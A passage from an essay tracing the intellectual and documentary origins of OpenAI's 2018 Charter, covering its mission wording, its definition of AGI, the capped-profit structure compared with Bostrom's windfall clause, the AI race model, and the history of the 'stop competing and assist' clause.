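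The jurors decided when Musk should have sued, but not whether the founders had made a binding promise to stay a nonprofit or to share their technology, or whether OpenAI had broken one. Although OpenAI won, its account of what "open" meant in 2015 is still, like Musk's, one litigant's reading of the emails.

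## The Charter's mission, definition of AGI and promise of shared benefit

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, a week after Altman sent Musk the draft. The Charter is under 500 words long and contains OpenAI's mission, a definition of AGI, and principles under four headings: shared benefits, safety, technical leadership and cooperation. In it, OpenAI told the public how it would behave as AGI came closer, whereas Altman's 2015 essays had given his own opinions and the founders' emails were private.

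### How OpenAI wrote it

OpenAI introduced the Charter as a strategy it had "refined over the past two years", with feedback from many people inside and outside the company, none of whom it named. By that account the work began around the spring of 2016, so the drafters had time to consider Bostrom's paper on openness and their own quarrel with Musk over who would control AGI.

The Charter's sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" can be traced in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in somebody else's interest, such as the duty company directors owe to shareholders. On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". By 2 April the draft had the wording that OpenAI published. Brockman may not have been the first to put it this way. *Not for Private Gain* (2025),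 an open letter in which former employees, lawyers and others opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, reports that Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". The line seems to come from the founders' argument about whether to become a business, and it has no obvious source in AI risk writing.

Tech Brew, reporting on a 2026 *New Yorker* article, writes that notes by Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI in 2016, show him arguing for the assist clause.

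The draft that Musk approved differs from the published Charter by only a few words. OpenAI changed "assiduously" to "diligently", which hardly matters, but it also made an important change by cutting "creative" from its definition of AGI.

Holden Karnofsky was unusually well placed among outsiders to influence the Charter. In March 2017, his Open Philanthropy Project granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and he joined the board as part of the arrangement. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), he and one other director would oversee the company's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman had once proposed Moskovitz as one of five people to govern AGI. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership, not from what OpenAI did with the money.

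Karnofsky was therefore on the board for the last year of the drafting, with responsibility for the subjects the Charter covers. It is harder to establish what he did there. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky wrote that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. The same commenter warned that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes, and Karnofsky's influence on the Charter could have been large or negligible.

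Karnofsky and Amodei were not independent influences, because an idea that reached one would soon have reached the other. GiveWell described Amodei as one of its scientific advisers in August 2015, before he worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky later became his brother-in-law.

### "Benefits all of humanity"

The Charter does not contain the terms "superintelligence", "existential", "extinction", "takeoff" or "control problem", which Bostrom uses. The term "AGI" came from other writers, chiefly Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who popularised it in the 2000s. If the drafters owed Bostrom anything, it is in what they committed OpenAI to do rather than in their vocabulary.

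The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity", and that it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". He hoped that individuals and organisations would adopt it voluntarily at first, and that it might later become law. He admitted that his wording was vague, but thought it would do as a starting point.

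In January 2017 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants had supported. The last, titled "Common Good", contains both of Bostrom's phrases, in reverse order, and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Bostrom was there, and whoever drafted that principle almost certainly took it from his book. Musk and Sutskever signed the Asilomar Principles, as did Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking, so at least two of OpenAI's founders had publicly endorsed Bostrom's principle fifteen months before the Charter. But a list of 23 agreeable statements is easy to sign, and both men may have forgotten the last one by the time it came to writing a mission.

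The wording is also very common in charitable language. The Rockefeller Foundation set out in 1913 to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world. The 1958 US law that created NASA dedicated activities in space to "the benefit of all mankind". A US charity has to serve the public rather than its owners, so a lawyer could have drafted something very similar without knowing Bostrom's work. OpenAI had used such language from the start. Its 2015 goal was to "benefit humanity as a whole", and Willison found the same phrase in the mission it reported to the tax authorities for 2016.

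The Charter's mission also omits "widely shared ethical ideals", the only part of Bostrom's principle that is recognizably his. On wording alone, the mission could as easily have come from ordinary charitable language as from Bostrom.

Charitable language doesn't so easily explain the Charter's use of the verb "ensure". In 2015 OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in a beneficial way, which described only its own research. The Charter's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, and OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. Not for Private Gain quotes Brockman putting it more bluntly, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." A cancer charity might promise to develop good drugs, but it would be odd for it to promise that all cancer drugs, including those made by others, will benefit the whole world.

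The promise makes more sense if AGI is a single event that could go well or badly for everyone at once. Bostrom had argued for that view at length, and his common good principle likewise applies to anyone who might build a superintelligence. The founders shared the view and had probably got it from AI risk writing. So the mission's scope, but not its wording, probably comes from that writing.

OpenAI also stated its mission without the term "artificial general intelligence". On 18 April, Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, presented the new Charter in testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) gives the company's goal as ensuring that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity", a goal that would have suited almost any technology company. Clark may have thought "artificial general intelligence" would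 sound strange to members of Congress. He talked about faked videos, jobs and the need to measure progress in AI, and he described safety research as the study of keeping increasingly powerful systems predictable.

### Power and misuse

In the same part of the Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This resembles the Asilomar item about one state or organisation, but there is a closer source within OpenAI. Seven months before the Charter was published, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that he might become the dictator.

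Bostrom was less hostile to concentrated power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) considered what the world should do if superintelligence made it easy for anyone to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. It suggested, among other things, preferring paths of development that would give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if coordination was about to fail. The published version thanks both Clark and Paul Christiano for comments, so at least two people who worked at OpenAI knew this line of thought. The Charter leans against concentrating power, but it doesn't quite rule the suggestion out, because somebody would have to decide whether a concentration of power that saved the world was "undue".

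The Charter's concern with harmful *uses* also fits Amodei and Karnofsky better than Bostrom. Someone who had read only *Superintelligence* would probably have worried first about the machine's own goals. In 2015, GiveWell reported Amodei's view that AI in the hands of governments, and the instability it could cause between states, might be among the most serious and least studied risks. GiveWell's staff thought that Bostrom's institute and MIRI had not made such scenarios a major focus. By the time OpenAI wrote the Charter, some of its employees had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI.

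### Defining AGI by work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson had also suggested measuring AI by jobs. He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Machines would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Luke Muehlhauser, who read Altman's drafts in 2015, had listed the test in a 2013 blog post for MIRI about what "AGI" might mean.

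Bostrom also needed a definition when he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a "high-level machine intelligence". GiveWell quotes their definition, which requires a machine to be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Bostrom reported the results in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace and her colleagues used a much stricter definition in a larger survey in 2016, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

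Karnofsky's organisation preferred the term "transformative AI", by which it meant, roughly, AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It left open how this would happen. In a more detailed definition in May 2016, Karnofsky listed several conditions, any one of which would be enough. One was that AI could do the tasks that then accounted for most full-time jobs in the world, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.

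A machine could meet some of these definitions but not others. Suppose it did every job about as well as an ordinary worker, at the same speed and cost. It would pass Nilsson's test, count as a high-level machine intelligence for Müller and Bostrom, and meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs. But it would not be AGI under the Charter, because it wouldn't outperform humans.

Suppose a system could make major discoveries in biology and physics but couldn't drive a van or run a shop. Karnofsky's definition would include it if the discoveries changed the world enough. He chose a broad term partly to cover such systems, and he also allowed for surveillance or weapons technology that changed society on that scale. The other definitions would exclude the science system, because science is a small part of what people do for a living.

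The phrase "highly autonomous" may also exclude the kind of AI tool that Karnofsky had accused MIRI of ignoring. GiveWell argued in 2015 that humanity could lose control of an AI only if it acted as an agent, choosing actions for their likely consequences. A system that only answered questions might not count as AGI under OpenAI's definition, however valuable its answers were. The drafters may have had Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents in mind, or they may have meant that the system should work without help, which is what Grace meant by "unaided".

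None of the four definitions mentions consciousness, understanding or the machine's goals, so either a harmless system or a lethal one could meet any of them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention goals either, but it covers "virtually all domains of interest", including those that nobody pays for. An exceptional ability to deceive its makers would therefore bring a machine closer to Bostrom's superintelligence, but not necessarily to OpenAI's AGI.

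The phrase "most economically valuable work" is also imprecise. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and the answer could change the date of AGI by years. The work itself also changes over time. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms, and machines now outdo humans at a great deal of that work, but nobody considers farm machinery close to AGI. People's remaining work is partly what machines cannot yet do, so the threshold may move as AI improves. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing his list of tasks as of 2016, but OpenAI's definition has no such date.

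The deleted word "creative" would also have changed the threshold. A system that designed, wrote and invented better than people might have counted as AGI under the draft that Musk saw, even if it could not do manual work. It might not count under the published text, because most paid work is not creative in the usual sense. OpenAI gave no reason for the change.

The Charter's definition is closest to Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. Both concern the economic importance of the work, not just the number of professions, and both require machines that work by themselves. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board ten months after he published his version, so he is a plausible source. But Müller and Bostrom had also used "most", Grace had used "better", and Bostrom and colleagues imagined machines that "could substitute for almost all human labor", except where customers want something made by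 a person. Altman, who had spent years judging start-ups by what people would pay for, could have thought of economic value himself. The definition therefore draws on ideas common among people who were forecasting AI and its effects, and owes little to Bostrom's account of superintelligence.

According to *Not for Private Gain*, OpenAI's later contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies. The Charter's definition of AGI therefore helped determine what OpenAI's largest investor was buying.

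### The profit cap and the windfall clause

Bostrom thought companies could follow the common good principle and still keep profits. He suggested that a firm could adopt a "windfall clause", under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the excess would go to all of humanity, shared evenly or by some other moral rule. Adopting the clause would cost almost nothing, because no ordinary firm expects to earn that much. But if many firms adopted it and kept their word, everyone would share in the profits if one of them caused an intelligence explosion.

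In March 2019 OpenAI announced an arrangement that looks very similar. A new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, could take money from investors while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected it to be lower in later rounds. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

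Altman had recommended Bostrom's book in 2015, so he had presumably come across the windfall clause, or at least had the chance to. His explanation of the cap also sounds like AI risk writing. Not for Private Gain quotes him as saying that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "not okay for one group of investors to have". A light cone is the region of space and time that can be reached from here without travelling faster than light. Ordinary investors have no need of the concept, but writers in Bostrom's circle use it to mean everything that humanity or its machines might ever get hold of. Bostrom himself usually writes of a "cosmic endowment".

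The emails suggest that the cap had a more practical origin. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering an "initial coin offering", a sale of digital tokens to the public, but members of its safety team objected and Musk refused to support it. By 25 March Altman had turned to another idea, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and kept Musk informed. Four or five large companies would invest, with their return "capped at 50x" if OpenAI produced an AGI that made money. A month later she described it as equity with "a fixed maximum return". In these messages the cap is a way to raise money without giving up the nonprofit. Altman described it similarly to Musk in October 2022, adding that the structure let the board cancel all equity "if needed for safety".

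Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also credit Altman in their 2026 *New Yorker* article. They call the structure byzantine and write that it "apparently did not exist until Altman devised it", in a passage that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #16*. This may be true of the structure as a whole, but limits on investors' returns are much older. Victorian housing companies in Britain built homes for workers and paid shareholders no more than about 5% a year, and British law limits the dividends of some social enterprises. Altman could have combined these ideas without help from Bostrom.

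The two schemes also differ. Bostrom's ceiling applies to a whole firm's profits each year, whereas OpenAI's applied once, to each investor's total return. If investors had put in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times, they could have received $100 billion altogether, while Bostrom's clause would let shareholders keep ten times that in a single year. Bostrom relied on firms thinking they would never reach the ceiling. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. Bostrom wanted the excess to go to everybody, while OpenAI gave it to a nonprofit whose board would decide how to use it.

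Bostrom's institute worked out the details of a windfall clause only in 2020, in a report by Cullen O'Keefe, who later worked at OpenAI, and several colleagues. The report came too late to influence the cap. Altman's reason for a cap was his belief that one company's AGI could be worth more than everything else, which he probably got from AI risk writing. It is unclear whether he also took the mechanism from Bostrom's clause. The emails show another way he could have arrived at it, and no known document mentions the clause.

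Karnofsky was the director with the closest ties to AI risk writing. Farrow and Marantz report that he objected during the conversion because he thought the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that several employees remember him abstaining. His complaint was about how much the nonprofit would get, so he is unlikely to have designed the terms.

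### The end of the cap

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that can pursue goals besides profit. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described this as only part of what Altman had wanted, since the nonprofit would keep control. Altman wrote to employees that the capped-profit structure had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". He thought it no longer made sense with many good AGI companies, and that everyone should simply have stock.

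Altman's explanation is better evidence that the cap drew on Bostrom than anything Altman wrote in 2019. By his own account, the cap depended on the possibility that one project would end up far ahead of the others, and he gave it up when he stopped expecting that. Bostrom had made the possibility of such a lead central to his book.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and ended the caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI gave investors all the profits above their caps for nothing in return.

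Whether the nonprofit lost by the change depends on how much money AGI makes. Let *R* be everything the owners ever receive and *C* the total of all the investors' and employees' caps. If the nonprofit had to wait until the caps were full, it would have received *R* − *C* under the old arrangement. Under the new one it receives 0.26*R*, ignoring the extra shares and any dilution of its stake. The two are equal when

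$$R-C=0.26R \quad\Rightarrow\quad R=\frac{C}{0.74}\approx 1.35\,C$$

If OpenAI's returns stay below the caps, the foundation does better with shares. If the returns are many times larger than the caps, the foundation gets about a quarter of the money instead of the nearly all it would have received under the caps. Bostrom proposed his clause for that second case.

Not for Private Gain's *November update* lists the Charter among the safeguards that remained, but reports that the nonprofit would no longer have the right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained twenty concessions before they allowed the restructuring. One concession, according to Not for Private Gain (2026), legally requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" when they make decisions about safety and security. In most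 other decisions, they have to weigh the interests of shareholders.

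## The promise to stop competing and assist a rival

The promise in OpenAI's Charter that would hurt its shareholders most takes up three sentences of the section on long-term safety. OpenAI worries that "late-stage AGI development" could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gives one example of what might trigger the promise, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People at OpenAI called this the "merge and assist" clause, although it doesn't contain the word "merge".

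### What OpenAI promised, and who decides

OpenAI was worried only about competition in the late stage of AGI development. The next part of the Charter says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so the plan was to compete until near the end and then stop. It did not explain how anyone would recognise the late stage, or how much time for precautions would be adequate.

"Value-aligned" has two meanings. In the Asilomar Principles, value alignment means that an AI system's goals match human values. People in effective altruism, the movement closest to Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, also use "value-aligned" for people and organisations that share their aims. The Charter applies the term to a project, so the second meaning fits better, but OpenAI didn't say whose values it meant.

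This condition mattered because the most obvious rival in 2018 was DeepMind. Seven months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Anyone who still had that fear could decide that DeepMind was not value-aligned and keep competing with it. Musk feared a DeepMind victory more than any of the others, yet he approved a draft that contained the promise.

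"Safety-conscious" is easier to satisfy, because it describes an attitude. A team can worry a great deal about safety and still build something dangerous.

The words "before we do" could mean that the rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, or that the rival looks likely to build it first. On either reading, the promise doesn't apply while OpenAI believes it is ahead, and people who run AI companies tend to be optimistic about their own company's chances.

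The promise is just as unclear about what OpenAI would have to do. OpenAI might stop training large models, stop selling products, or do neither and only lend the rival some researchers. It promised to stop competing with "this project", so it could presumably keep competing with everyone else. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would have to accept its help and agree to any case-by-case terms.

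The example of a trigger looks precise, though OpenAI wrote only that a typical one "might be" of this kind. Suppose a project has the same chance *q* of building AGI in each year, provided it has not already done so. Its chance over two years is better than even if

$$1-(1-q)^2>\tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q>1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.29$$

OpenAI would therefore stop competing when a rival had a little over a 29% chance of success per year, and almost half the time two years would then pass without AGI. Two rivals could also meet the condition at once. If each had an independent 60% chance, at least one would succeed 84% of the time, but OpenAI would have no rule for choosing which to help.

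OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival has met the conditions. The Charter gives nobody outside the company the right to make that decision, and it sets no date for considering it.

### The race model

Scott Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral had already made the founders think about careless competitors. Two years before that, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modeled a more general version of the argument mathematically. In its model, all the teams would prefer to be careful, but they cut corners because they are afraid of losing.

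Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. For everyone, that AI is a success with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

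A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and letting someone else win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway,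 it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). There are longer formulas for the case in which each team knows its own capability, and for the case in which every team knows everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

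| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster, and extra teams usually raise it. But extra teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

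Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is ahead of the second team by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

That last formula shows what the assist clause might achieve. Suppose three teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and all three know these figures. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the third team also drops out, the leader has no reason to take any risk because it has no competitors.

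The model also suggests two problems with the promise. First, to know when a rival is close, OpenAI would need good information about the rival's capabilities, and in the model such information makes the race more dangerous. Second, OpenAI promised to stand aside only for a project it trusted. In the model, teams that trust each other completely have zero enmity and already avoid cutting corners. The promise does not apply to the dangerous leader, which is one that OpenAI would consider hostile or reckless. The promise might reassure a careful rival that does not trust OpenAI, but the model cannot represent that case because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity.

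The model also doesn't test whether there will be a race of this kind. It assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to matter more than all the later ones, and that a team gets ahead by being less careful. Someone who expects several companies to reach AGI at about the same time, with none dominating the others, has much less reason to worry about who finishes first.

### Bostrom and Asilomar on working together

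Bostrom used the same argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading group covered the chapter in March 2015. According to her summary in *Superintelligence 28*, his central point is that when several projects are close and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. She found one part of his description unclear. If precautions had only downsides, she wrote in her notes on the chapter, nobody would take any, even without competitors. In reality the winner has to live in the world it put at risk, so a race may reduce safety below what people want without eliminating it.

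Bostrom's remedy was collaboration, which he thought would reduce haste, leave more money for safety, let people share ideas about the control problem and spread the benefits more fairly. Competing teams could pool their efforts, companies could merge or buy stakes in each other, or states could set up an international project. A reader in Grace's group objected that a party that gained an advantage was unlikely to share it with its competitors. The assist clause partly avoids this objection because the obligation falls on the follower, who has less to give up than the leader.

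By 2018 many other people were worried about AI races. Under item 5 of the Asilomar Principles, "Race Avoidance", teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" (the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reproduces the list). Musk and Sutskever had signed the principles. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to "actively cooperate" with other institutions, but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence of borrowing. In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute published a follow-up article on how researchers worldwide could develop safety standards together when companies in China and elsewhere were trying to catch up with American and European ones. At about the same time, people outside Bostrom's circle held a workshop on races, and GoodAI's *AI Race Avoidance* describes plans for a public competition to find solutions.

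The clause's opening worry was therefore a common one. The clause's drafters probably got it from AI risk writing, where it had been worked out most fully, but the wording doesn't point to any one text.

### The search for an earlier promise

"Safety-conscious" is ordinary English, and engineers used it long before anyone worried about AGI. Amodei had used it himself at the end of October 2013, when he, Karnofsky and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's plans. He was talking about how people design software, not about which organisations deserve help. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records him saying that engineers did not build perceptual systems, such as programs that recognise images, in "a safety-conscious way", though he doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily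 be dangerous.

The conversation contains a closer match in substance. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought MIRI's work would be useful only to a project that had been deeply concerned about safety from the start, but that project did not have to be in "MIRI's basement". He was prepared for somebody else to build the AI, and to let them use MIRI's work, if they were careful enough. Karnofsky then asked whether MIRI should be planning to build its own friendly AI, "maybe with another organization", or producing "public goods".

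Amodei and Karnofsky, who both later had a part in the Charter, had therefore heard Yudkowsky distinguish between AI projects worth helping and the rest. Karnofsky's term "public goods" is also in the Charter, where OpenAI promises to provide them, but the term is common in economics. The transcript doesn't show that either man accepted Yudkowsky's view. Karnofsky opened the meeting by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing. Muehlhauser mentioned that he was starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft of Bostrom's book, so Amodei at least knew about the book months before it came out.

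The nearest known precedent for the promise is advice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was "to encourage groups to merge", and they listed joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. Their advice was for people who might influence the teams, and they did not suggest that a team commit in advance to step aside.

No known earlier text contains a promise by an organisation building AI to stop competing and help a rival. One reason may be that hardly any of the people who wrote about AI races were competing to build AI themselves. MIRI had no project close to AGI to give up, and Bostrom's institute did not build AI. OpenAI was the first organisation whose staff knew this literature well and whose researchers could plausibly be the first or second to build AGI.

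Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, the two leading laboratories, were already cooperating on safety research. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), an interview from the summer before the Charter, includes a paper on training AI from human preferences that Amodei and Christiano of OpenAI wrote with Shane Legg, Jan Leike and another colleague at DeepMind. The laboratories kept competing during this work, and the assist clause went much further than such cooperation.

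### Amodei's notes and Microsoft's veto

Most of what outsiders know about the clause's origin comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (title from the introduction to a podcast about the article, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Farrow and Marantz obtained private notes that Amodei had kept for years on his time at OpenAI, along with emails and memos, more than two hundred pages in all.

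By Amodei's account, he had begun to doubt the founders' motives by 2018. He wrote that everything was "a rotating set of schemes to raise money", and that OpenAI needed to state clearly what it would and would not do. Early that year he started drafting a charter, and over several weeks he urged Altman and Brockman to include the assist clause. His account is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it had refined the strategy for two years, since he may have written down ideas others had been discussing. He could also have been the main author. Neither Altman nor Brockman has published an account of the drafting.

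OpenAI gave up less by making the promise in 2018 than it would have later. Google had far more money and computers, and Musk still believed at the end of that year that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. A laboratory that expects to come second loses little by promising to help the winner, and may gain some influence over how the winner behaves.

In the spring of 2019, OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei, who led the safety team, had helped present the deal to Bill Gates, but many of his colleagues feared that Microsoft would insist on terms that overrode the Charter. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the assist clause, and Altman agreed to it.

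In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that the contract now let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to Farrow and Marantz, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told the journalists that he does not remember this.

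Altman did not deny in his reply that the provision existed, and Farrow and Marantz report no denial from OpenAI or Microsoft. The evidence for the confrontation is weaker and comes mainly from Amodei's recollection and notes. He left in 2020 to found Anthropic, a direct competitor, and elsewhere in the notes he wrote that the problem with OpenAI was "Sam himself". But he did not write the notes for publication.

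The veto may not have destroyed the promise, although Amodei thought it had. OpenAI had promised to stop competing and to assist, and it could do both without a merger, for example by shutting down its largest training runs and sending its researchers to advise the rival. But the most valuable help would probably be to hand over the whole organisation, with its staff, computers and unpublished research, and a contract that let Microsoft forbid mergers might well have prevented that. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced that its investors agreed to put the Charter ahead of their financial interests. Microsoft's veto made that announcement misleading at the very least.

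Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a provision, separate from the assist clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the provision from 2019 until the two companies dropped it in April 2026. Its history shows how much the meaning of "AGI" could change. In a 2023 agreement, according to *The Information*, the companies treated AGI as a system able to earn the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. If OpenAI applied that test to the assist clause, a rival would be close to AGI when its systems were close to being able to earn that much, regardless of what else they could do.

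### From assisting to collaborating

OpenAI soon described cooperation in a way that was harder to reconcile with the promise. In July 2019, shortly after Amodei found the veto, its policy researchers published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The paper treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer all of them to be careful but none wants to be careful alone. This applies the race model's reasoning to ordinary AI products. The paper names five factors that make cooperation easier, including trust between developers and large shared gains. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Cooperation on safety*, says that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete" but by taking appropriate precautions. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had promised in the Charter to cease competing. The two positions are consistent if the post is about the present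 and the Charter is about the last two years before AGI, but OpenAI did not draw that distinction in the passage.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman described the clause as committing OpenAI to help other organisations "to advance safety" and not to race them once AGI was close. A draft he had shown Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, lacked the words "to advance safety". Soares did not prompt the change, as he had no complaint about the sentence and called the clause "really cool".

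This small addition alters the promise. Under the Charter, OpenAI would help another project build AGI. In the final 2023 text, OpenAI seems to be offering help with safety work, which it could give while still developing its own AGI, only more slowly. Altman may only have wanted to explain the clause's purpose, since he was describing the Charter rather than amending it, and he kept the contrast with racing. But he left out the two-year trigger, the conditions the rival must meet and the words "stop competing".

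Another sentence in the same essay had more influence on OpenAI's later wording. Altman wrote that "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. Under such coordination, several developers would slow down together without any of them having to stop competing.

OpenAI's view of AGI also changed. Its later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to see AGI as a single moment when its systems would suddenly become able to change the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The assist clause makes much more sense on the older view, because a promise to step aside when a rival is close to AGI requires a definite point at which AGI arrives. The statement calls safety a "collective effort" and lists ways to help other developers, such as publishing research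 and sharing tests, but the list doesn't include stepping aside for one of them.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, doesn't mention the clause either. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems well enough "before proceeding further with our work". He had used the phrase "AGI efforts" in 2023 when writing about a joint slowdown, and the new sentence seems to derive from that passage rather than from the assist clause. OpenAI would pause and then continue its own work. The sentence is broader than the assist clause in one respect, since OpenAI could work with any other developer, not only a value-aligned one. It is also weaker, because Altman writes about what he expects, whereas OpenAI wrote "we commit" in the Charter.

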